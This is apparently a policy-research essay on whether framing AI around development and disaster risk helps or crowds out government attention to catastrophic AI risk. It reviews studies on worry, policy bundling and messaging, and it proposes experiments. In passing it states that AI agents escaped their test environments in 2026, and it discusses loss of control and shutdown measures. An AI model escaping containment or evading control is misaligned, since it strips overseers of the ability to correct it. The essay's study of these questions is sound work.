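Hearing about AI's benefits could make people either more or less worried about catastrophe. A headline about AI that detects eye disease shows that the technology is powerful, which might make readers more willing to believe that it could also be dangerous. Or the headline could give them a favourable impression of AI in general and make every danger seem less likely.

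Development messages also often warn that poorer countries will be left behind. This warning may affect people differently from a message about AI's benefits, and none of the four groups read headlines specifically about it.

### Worry and attention

The psychologist Elke Weber hypothesized that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when one threat becomes more prominent they worry less about others. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, trace the idea to Weber's work in the 1990s on why concern about the environment rises and falls. Weber and Lorraine Whitmarsh, one of Evensen's co-authors, each later found that the 2008 recession had displaced some concern about climate change.

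The COVID-19 pandemic offered a better test, because a new threat appeared suddenly and affected nearly everyone. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino, Weber and colleagues, 2020) drew on about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. As COVID-19 cases rose, tweets and news coverage about climate change and terrorism fell, but people reported more worry about both. Those who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to become more worried about the climate.

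Sisco and colleagues concluded that attention is limited but worry does not seem to be. But they relied on correlations over time, so a general rise in anxiety could have increased both worries. They also found that attention to the economy and unemployment rose along with attention to COVID-19, presumably because the pandemic was damaging the economy. A second subject may therefore gain attention if people see it as part of the same problem. Whether talk of AI for development draws attention away from catastrophic risk may depend on whether people see the two as one subject.

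Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in the UK in April 2019 and June 2020. On three of four measures, their view of how serious climate change was did not change significantly. On the fourth, the threat to themselves and their families, it fell by only 0.1 points on a five-point scale. During the pandemic, the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% to 0.064%. This does not necessarily mean that other topics crowded out tweets about climate, since people may have been tweeting more in total.

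Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry. If so, their findings would apply less well to AI. Climate change had been a public issue for decades, but few people had thought about losing control of AI before 2023, so a competing worry might displace that concern more easily.

Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 people in wartime Ukraine in late 2023. Of those who said the war had changed their lives completely, 56% were highly concerned about severe weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those the war had affected relatively little. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for gender, age, region and whether people lived in a town.

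The researchers suggest that severe trauma may make people more alert to other threats. But they surveyed people only once and had no data from before the war. People who are anxious by temperament might have scored high on both questions, and some respondents may not have separated the environmental damage of the war from climate change.

Other results are less reassuring. Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe an experiment by Genschel and others in which Europeans supported climate policies less when the message they read also mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression. A German experiment by Rinscheid and Koos found no such drop when people considered the war in Ukraine, but a Norwegian study found a small decline in climate concern during the pandemic. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed.

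Researchers may disagree partly because they measure different things. Worry stayed steady in several of the studies, attention usually fell, and support for policy fell in at least one experiment. If AI follows the same pattern, an official who spends a week hearing about the digital divide may remain just as worried about catastrophe but do less about it. Surveys that measure only worry would miss that change. Such a change would also be consistent with the summits, where leaders had less time for catastrophic risk once there were more topics.

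### Does a popular policy help an unpopular one?

Governments sometimes bundle a popular policy with a less popular one, hoping to win support for the second. The most direct tests of this approach come from climate policy, because politicians have often combined emissions cuts with spending on jobs, welfare or infrastructure.

For *Neutral and negative effects of policy bundling on support for decarbonization* (2024), Marshall, Anderson and colleagues surveyed 2,521 American adults in 2021. One group rated four climate policies, such as a carbon tax and subsidies for energy research, on their own. Four other groups rated the same policies, each paired with an additional policy. Ratings ran from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

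| Additional policy | Change in average support | Gap between liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.27 |
| Better roads, bridges and railways | −0.01 | 0.23 |
| Economic redistribution | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Social justice | −0.05 | 0.35 |
| A pause on new environmental regulations | −0.08 | 0.13 |

No bundle increased support, and the last two in the table reduced it significantly. Social justice policies reduced support among conservatives without increasing it among liberals. The pause on regulations narrowed the gap between the two sides, but only because liberals became less supportive.

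According to Marshall and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes found that bundling climate policy with some economically progressive policies raised overall support, because Democrats liked the package more and Republicans liked it no less. But when Marshall and colleagues tested several policies from the same debate, including a public health insurance option and higher taxes on rich households, they found no gain. The effect of bundling therefore seems to depend on the details of the package and perhaps on political conditions, which makes it an unreliable way to build support.

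Infrastructure is the closest of these additions to development. It was popular across the political spectrum, but adding it made no measurable difference. The margin of error was about ±0.04, so the experiment rules out a large gain or loss. Marshall and colleagues infer that people don't judge a package only by the parts they like, and suggest that they may give more weight to the parts they dislike.

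This implies that voters who want AI in clinics might like a programme less if it came with strict safety rules, and voters who want strict rules might distrust one that also promised rapid adoption. But climate policy divides Americans sharply by party, so bundling policies could work differently for AI or in other countries.

People can also support a package without supporting its least popular part. Marshall and colleagues asked for one rating of each pair, so the ratings don't show how people felt about each half. Suppose two officials both slightly support a programme of rural clinics and AI safety tests. One mildly likes both parts, while the other is enthusiastic about the clinics but dislikes the tests. They would give the programme the same rating, but only the second would cut the tests as soon as money ran short. A researcher could tell them apart by asking what they would cut.

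### What gets legislators' attention

Most of these experiments involve members of the public, who do not write summit agendas or ministry budgets. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports an exception, a field experiment with lawmakers. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, nearly all of those in office. They randomly assigned each legislator one of six versions of the email.

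Some versions told a story, such as the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition, or growing competition between the US and China. Others gave expert information, and one simply described the think tank. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether legislators clicked a link to a story or fact sheet, or registered for or attended a webinar about AI.

Legislators who received a story engaged 30% more than those who received only the basic description. This increase is relative, so a 10% engagement rate would rise to 13%. Expert information raised engagement about as much. In both parties, emails about AI's economic and geopolitical importance attracted no more interest than emails about its social and ethical effects.

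The equal response is evidence against the idea that politicians will listen only to arguments about growth. However, none of the messages was about catastrophe. Because each legislator received only one message, the experiment shows that both subjects can attract interest separately, but not what happens when they compete for the same politician's time. Clicking on a link also takes much less commitment than supporting a bill.

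*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) examined the economic, geopolitical and ethical frames in American debates on AI. It found that public attention influenced policymakers only when it concerned AI's economic side. If this also holds for catastrophic risk, the public could become more worried about it without much effect on policy. But catastrophe was not one of the three frames, and the study appeared before the AI incidents of 2026.

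### Jobs and children move voters more than extinction

Campaigners want to know which messages would make people sign a petition or contact a politician. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

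Participants saw four of 18 messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling. Each person did this 15 times, seeing each message about three times on average. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

The theme of weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in the test, while talk of extinction and similarly diffuse threats failed. The interest in this more concrete kind of disaster complicates the claim that catastrophe doesn't motivate people, because an AI-assisted biological attack would be a catastrophe under California's law and most other definitions.

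The method also measures only relative appeal. One theme has to come last even if every message is persuasive, and a message can lose to another without making anyone less concerned. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI. So people can worry about a danger without feeling moved to act on it, much as worry about the climate persisted in 2020 while attention to it fell.

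Trippenbach and colleagues think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to engage with dangers outside their experience. They recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children to create demand for AI regulation, which they hope will also reduce the larger risks. This is a form of crowding in that relies on everyday worries where others rely on development. But the survey did not test whether people who sign a petition about jobs would later support limits on frontier models. A government could respond to that petition with retraining schemes and do nothing about loss of control.

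Events may also have changed which messages work. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the influence of *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, partly to many people's memories of the destruction of the Second World War. By the same reasoning, AI agents that escaped their test environment in 2026 may have made loss of control easier to imagine than it was in October 2025.

### How to test the claim directly

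Two other American experiments are partly relevant. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a study that assigned 1,200 people to a control group or to one of three articles on AI risk, including a fearful one and a more hopeful one. All three articles explained how AI could cause a catastrophe, so the study compares ways of warning people. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, presented AI's effects on the environment as positive or negative to 2,142 people. This is closer to a development message, but it concerns the environment rather than catastrophe.

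A direct test would need at least four groups, ideally of officials who draft agendas or budgets. They would come from several countries, including some with no frontier developers. The officials would all read texts of the same length. The table gives invented results for how many hours each group then assigns to catastrophic risk when planning a summit.

| | No warning about catastrophe | Warning about catastrophe |
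|---|---|---|
| No development message | 2 hours | 6 hours |
| Development message | 2 hours | 4 hours |

The first group would read something neutral about AI, since just thinking about the subject might affect people's answers. In this example, officials who see no warning assign 2 hours whether or not they read the development message. But the message reduces the effect of the warning, which adds 4 hours without the message (6 − 2) and only 2 hours with it (4 − 2). An experiment that left out the right-hand column would not detect this, even though many real summit texts contain both kinds of message.

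Half of the officials could plan a summit of fixed length, where adding an hour for one subject means taking it from another. The rest could choose the summit's length, which would help to separate crowding out from dilution. All of them would also rate how worried they were, since worry and attention might not change together. Finally, they would divide a budget between safety and development, then learn that they had to cut it by a third. Their cuts would show whether support for the whole package protected its less popular part.

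Finding enough officials would be the main difficulty. For a comparison of two equal groups with the usual statistical standards (a 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the number needed in each group is about

*n* = 15.7 × *s*² ÷ *d*²,

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much answers vary, and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. If worry ratings on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 2.5, detecting a change of 0.3 points takes about 1,090 people per group. With only 100 officials per group, the experiment could reliably detect a change of about 1 point, several times larger than most of the effects that Hoes and Gilardi found. Testing whether one message weakens another would take more people still.

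Short texts might also have too little effect. Reading five headlines is much less exposure than a diplomat can get from years of meetings whose stated purpose is development. Researchers could send material over several months and follow up later, but participants might drop out or discuss what they had read with colleagues assigned to other groups.

Researchers could study behaviour instead of opinions at the next Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in May 2027. The organisers could send half of the delegations a briefing that opens with AI for development, and the other half the same briefing with severe risks first. Researchers could then count how many delegations in each half mentioned severe risks in their statements. Even if all 193 UN members took part, the trial could reliably detect only a change of about 20 percentage points or more, assuming half of the delegations would normally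 mention severe risks.

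## Can a development framing bring more governments to catastrophic risk?

Supporters of a development framing hope that it will give governments reasons of their own to prevent an AI catastrophe. Disaster policy is the best place to test this hope, because a UN office has already presented existential risk as a development problem. In 2015, the year they adopted the SDGs, UN members agreed on the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, under which they aim to cut deaths and losses from disasters by 2030. The number of countries with a national disaster strategy rose from 55 in 2015 to 125 in 2021, according to the United Nations' *Main findings and recommendations of the midterm review* (2023). Many of these countries probably have officials who plan for floods and epidemics but nobody who works on frontier AI.

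These officials also have a practical reason to care about rare events. Disasters killed an average of 42,833 people a year between 2015 and 2021, a figure that apparently excludes COVID-19. In 2020 alone, governments reported 599,239 deaths from the pandemic, about 14 times as many. One very large event can therefore outweigh years of progress against ordinary disasters.

### Existential risk as "risk-informed development"

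The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) extended this concern to AI and biotechnology in *Existential risk and rapid technological change* (2023), a study for the framework's midterm review. UNDRR argued that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits in the past, but that this is no longer true because technology is changing too fast for governments to keep up and the worst case is becoming more likely. UNDRR considers that the Sendai Framework covers both technological hazards and existential risk. If so, governments could act on them under an agreement they already have.

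UNDRR also accepted that new technologies can do a lot for the SDGs. It asked for "risk-informed development", which means considering the dangers of a project while planning it. For example, a government that wanted AI to run its power grid would prepare for failures and attacks before connecting the AI.

Maxime Stauffer, the study's lead author, presented it at a workshop in May 2023 that drew 108 people from 52 countries. According to IRDR's *New Technology vs Disaster Risk Reduction* (2023), a summary by the research programme that organised the workshop, he said the main weakness was that governments react to dangers after they appear. Stauffer runs the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Swiss non-profit, so someone who already worked on long-term risks took the argument to disaster officials. The development framing got him a hearing at the UN, but it would count as crowding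 in only if it led to more attention, commitments or money.

There is little sign that governments did more. The UN's official summary of the midterm review, dated 31 January 2023, drew on consultations in 75 member states. It mentions "global catastrophic risk" once, in a sentence about governments struggling with environmental change and other complex dangers. It calls climate change an "existential threat" and describes AI as useful for analysing disaster data. None of its 54 paragraphs of recommendations deals with dangers from AI.

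The timing may partly explain this. UNDRR's study was on the review's website by mid-March, so officials may have drafted the summary without it. But governments raised similar themes when they met in May. According to IISD's *High-Level Meeting on the Midterm Review of the Sendai Framework* (2023), delegates called for better governance, investment in resilience and a focus on prevention. These are general measures, though they could help against an AI catastrophe.

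The study is not known to have led to any government programme or budget for AI catastrophes. Disaster policy also has little money for prevention. In 2018 and 2019, 4.1% of disaster-related aid went to prevention and preparedness, and many countries spend less than 1% of their national budget on reducing disaster risk. An official who added loss of control over AI to a disaster plan might have to fund that work from the same small budget as flood defences.

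### What disaster experts thought was missing

*Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) examined which hazards could grow into a global catastrophe. They wrote it for UNDRR and the International Science Council, an association of scientific organisations, and the Simon Institute paid for their literature review and survey. They defined a global catastrophe as an event that could kill at least 10% of the world's population or change humanity's future course, but from which humanity could recover. They estimated that COVID-19 killed about 0.1% of the population.

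The researchers started with UNDRR's list of 302 hazards and used 254 survey responses from experts. For each hazard, they calculated what share of the experts who answered said it could escalate. All 26 people who answered about international armed conflict said yes (100%). Flash floods had 38 yes answers and 39 no answers (49%). The researchers excluded hazards with fewer than five answers.

The ten hazards with the highest agreement were:

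- volcanic gases and aerosols;
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms;
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption and failures of internet-connected devices;
- international armed conflict and the environmental damage it causes.

AI could not make this list because it was not among the 302 hazards. Respondents themselves named AI and climate change as missing, so Stauffer and colleagues treated both as drivers that can create or worsen other hazards. They also described AI as an existential risk in its own right. They do not say how many respondents mentioned AI, but this is some evidence that people in disaster policy will think of it without a prompt.

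The ranking is less reliable. A hazard with five yes answers and no noes would score 100% and rank above one with 60 yes answers and one no, which would score 98%. Specialists may also have overrated the hazards they study. Either problem could help explain why algal blooms and nuclear winter both ranked in the top ten.

Disaster policy has produced a firmer commitment in the United States. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years. The resulting assessment, by the research organisation RAND (2024), covers AI, asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. Concern about disasters can therefore lead a government to assess the risks of AI without a development framing such as the SDGs.

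### Can failure on the SDGs make a catastrophe more likely?

*Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries* points out that a catastrophe could undo decades of development. Tom Cernev and Richard Fenner also looked at the reverse, in which failure to develop makes a catastrophe more likely. Their paper *The importance of achieving foundational Sustainable Development Goals in reducing global risk* links all 17 goals in a causal loop diagram, with arrows showing how progress on one affects another.

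Some arrows form reinforcing loops. For example, poverty keeps children out of school, and poor schooling later keeps their incomes low. Cernev and Fenner identified four foundational goals, on poverty, health, oceans and life on land. They then compared the diagram with global threats to find leverage points, where action could most reduce the danger. The most important were climate action and education, followed by goals on hunger, growth, responsible consumption, and peace and strong institutions.

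The arrows come from a review of earlier research, and their direction alone is not enough to predict the size of an effect. Suppose a country initially loses 10 points on some measure of development, and each trip round the loop adds a further loss half the size of the previous one. The total loss approaches 20 points (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on). If each further loss is only a tenth of the previous one, the total is about 11. A government choosing between schools and AI safety would need to know which fraction is closer to the truth.

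The analysis is more useful for pandemics than for AI. Better clinics help people in normal times and slow the spread of a new disease, so health policy also helps prevent catastrophe. With AI, development may instead increase the risk, because growth funds more powerful models and wider access gives more people the means to misuse them. Education and strong institutions could reduce the danger by producing capable regulators, but they could also produce more people able to build dangerous systems. A country could make excellent progress on the SDGs while the risk from frontier AI increased.

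### Present harms that add up

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, one of the philosophers who want a broad definition of AI safety, offers another link between development and catastrophe in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). She distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe comes from a sudden event, such as a superhuman system taking control. In an accumulative one, smaller harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her examples include manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and the loss of trust.

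Imagine a country that can withstand a shock of size 10. Distrust, unemployment and dependence on a few fragile computer systems each reduce that limit by 2, leaving 4. A cyberattack of size 5 would once have been a serious but manageable emergency, but now it is more than the country can withstand.

If this account is right, some programmes that address present harms, such as making elections harder to manipulate or keeping clinics running during a cyberattack, also reduce existential risk. Governments that pursue them for development would be helping to prevent a catastrophe even if they never mentioned one. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives some support for distinguishing sudden from gradual risks, since it lists sudden and gradual loss of control as separate dangers.

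However, Kasirzadeh describes a possible path and does not estimate its probability. Societies often recover from combinations of war, recession and distrust, and nobody knows how much AI would have to worsen these problems to prevent recovery. Her argument also makes it easy for a ministry to count almost any digital inclusion project as a defence against collapse, much as donors attached climate labels to ordinary aid. And even a very resilient society could collapse after a sudden loss of control over AI, so work on accumulative risk can't replace work on decisive risk.

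### Whose catastrophes count?

Most academic research on existential risk comes from a few rich countries. In *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani (2025) searched a database and found that authors in the US and Britain accounted for 64.8% of publications, while authors in Africa accounted for 1.1%. The search covered English-language academic work and missed much of the field's informal writing. They also found no institution in Africa or Asia explicitly focused on global catastrophic risk, although the ILINA Program, a research group in Nairobi that works on AI safety, comes close.

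Critics object that such a small group should not decide what humanity fears most. In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue that the field's dominant approach does not represent most people's values and serves elites who help create the risks. They want researchers to study catastrophes separately from what makes humanity's future valuable. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) add that people's idea of the worst case depends on their culture and circumstances. Someone whose village has no clinic may reasonably see a delay in useful AI as a serious harm.

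The fairness argument is that an agenda that rich countries set may ignore harm that people elsewhere suffer now. It may also restrict their access to technology, which is the "gatekeeping" that Pakistan's foreign minister warned of at the UN. A government can accept both points and still support some common rules. Gwagwa and Mollema want countries to agree on the main benefits and harms of AI and on essential standards, because without agreement a few powerful states and companies would set the terms. Governments that share this view have a reason to join talks on catastrophic risk, provided they can help write the rules.

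They also have a lot to lose. The least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states have 11.6% of the population covered by Sendai disaster reporting but about 25% of the deaths and missing people, roughly twice their share. They have 2.2% of the economic output but 11.3% of the losses, about five times their share. If an AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack followed the same pattern, poor countries would suffer most relative to their size. Human extinction would spare no one. *Development at Risk* (2025), from the UN Development Programme, likewise rejects the idea that complex risks are only a problem for poor countries, and warns that some could threaten the existence of rich and poor alike.

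Cecil Abungu, who founded the ILINA Program, and his co-authors made the case to these governments directly in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (2024). Some people in these regions already care. In the survey for the *UN Global Risk Report*, concern about AI and other new technologies stood out in North Africa and Asia. The respondents were people with a professional interest in global risks, so their answers may not reflect public opinion.

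A government that would benefit from preventing a catastrophe will not necessarily pay for prevention. Suppose a safety programme costs 30 units and spares each of 100 countries an expected loss of 1. The programme is worth 100 to them together but only 1 to each, so no country would pay for it alone, and each would prefer the others to fund it. UNDP calls risk reduction a public good that governments undersupply. A development framing may therefore lead poorer countries to contribute votes and ideas much sooner than money. Those votes could still matter at the UN, where these countries are a majority.

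### A goal for after 2030

The Sendai Framework and the SDGs both expire in 2030, which gives governments a chance to include catastrophic risk in the agreements that replace them. Some advocates want a separate goal on preventing global catastrophes, arguing that it would be a foundation for the other goals and need not compete with them. Someone who wants to end poverty would have a reason to support it without accepting any theory about the value of future generations.

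In *Beyond 2030* (2024), Cernev and Fenner instead propose replacing the 17 goals with seven, on environmental limits, growth within those limits, basic services, poverty and hunger, inequality, health and education, and institutions and partnerships. None of the seven is about catastrophic risks. Cernev and Fenner would cover those risks, including AI, in an updated Sendai Framework that runs alongside the goals, and would design the goals themselves to keep the risks low.

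The new goals would run from 2030 to 2050. Every five years, governments would assess the risks of missing their targets and suggest corrections. That is slow for AI, since ChatGPT did not exist five years before the end of 2026. The UN's scientific panel on AI can already publish a short brief within months of a new danger, so a five-yearly review would be better for checking whether governments had acted on the panel's warnings.

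A separate goal would be more visible and would give campaigners a promise to cite. But it would add to a list that critics already consider too long, and the SDGs' weak effect on budgets suggests it would bring in little money. The Sendai option fits existing institutions better, but the midterm review shows that AI can be overlooked there.

No government is known to have adopted either proposal. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, leaders asked a UN forum to consider in September 2027 how to advance sustainable development by 2030 and beyond. If supporters want catastrophic risk in the next agenda, they will need some governments to propose it around then.

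### What disaster language can lose

If governments adopt the language of disaster policy, they may prepare for an AI catastrophe without trying to stop it. Disaster officials usually deal with events they cannot prevent, such as earthquakes, so they strengthen buildings, issue warnings and plan for recovery. But people build AI systems, and they can decide not to build or release a dangerous one. The table compares some possible safety measures with their nearest equivalents in disaster policy.

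| Measure against an AI catastrophe | Nearest equivalent in disaster policy | What governments might drop |
|---|---|---|
| Backup systems for power grids and hospitals | Resilient infrastructure | Very little |
| Compulsory incident reports from developers | Early warning systems | The duty on developers |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Risk assessment | The power to block a release |
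| A reliable way to shut down a model | "Circuit breakers" that halt an escalating disaster | Control over the model itself |
| Limits on what developers may build | None | The whole measure |

Stauffer and colleagues came close to this problem in their report. They briefly warned about misaligned AI, but none of their eight closing recommendations mentions AI. They recommended measures such as better risk models, cooperation between governments and companies, and plans to stop disasters from escalating. General advice is useful because it also covers hazards that nobody has foreseen, but a minister could follow all of it without asking an AI developer to change anything.

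UNDP's report has a similar emphasis. Its summary presents AI as one of several technologies that are changing jobs, behaviour and government, and recommends broader measures of development, better governance and more international cooperation. Both reports show that governments could promise more resilience and cooperation without limiting dangerous models, but neither shows that officials removed stronger proposals on AI to please development ministries.

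### How to protect catastrophic risk in a wider agenda

A reserved budget is the most direct protection against losing money or staff. In the economists' model of an official with two tasks, it kept 4 hours of work on catastrophic risk that would otherwise have gone to crop advice. Poorer countries already use something similar for disasters. According to the UN's midterm summary, The Gambia, Liberia, Malawi, Mauritius, Togo and Tanzania have made budgets for emergency preparedness and response compulsory. This shows that such budgets are politically possible, but not that they prevent other programmes from taking the money.

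India's AI mission shows how a separate budget line can fail, because its safety pillar is tiny and mostly covers subjects such as bias and privacy. A reserve for catastrophic risk would need a minimum amount and a narrow definition, for example work on loss of control and AI-assisted mass-casualty weapons.

A separate negotiating track for catastrophic risk would protect the time leaders spend on it and the wording of agreements about it. Some governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration and later signed the Paris Call, which used stronger language. This may be because the Paris Call came from a forum with a narrower purpose, although alarm about AI had also grown in the meantime. Rich countries might keep a separate track to themselves. The UN's scientific panel avoided this problem by including members from every region, and it still warned of catastrophe.

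It also matters which officials are responsible. Stauffer and colleagues think the central parts of government should probably handle global catastrophic risks, because emergency agencies already have enough to do. A prime minister's office can give orders to the ministries for technology, health and security, which a disaster agency usually can't do. Their reasoning is sensible, but they don't compare countries that have tried each arrangement.

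Lawmakers can also require regular assessments, as Congress did in 2022. That law led to a published assessment that covers AI, so a legal duty can keep a government studying the subject when political interest fades. But an assessment does not oblige anyone to act on its findings. Specific promises can also go unfulfilled, as the abandoned risk thresholds from Seoul show.

The more these protections separate catastrophic risk from development, the less reason some governments will have to take part. The UN's panel has suggested regional AI safety institutes, which might reduce this problem. For instance, one team at an institute in East Africa could test farm and health tools in local languages while a second team, with its own budget, tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Governments would get a service they wanted and staff who could judge developers' safety claims for themselves.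 But to stop a dangerous model, they would still need the cooperation of the countries where developers build it, or the power to keep it out of their own markets.
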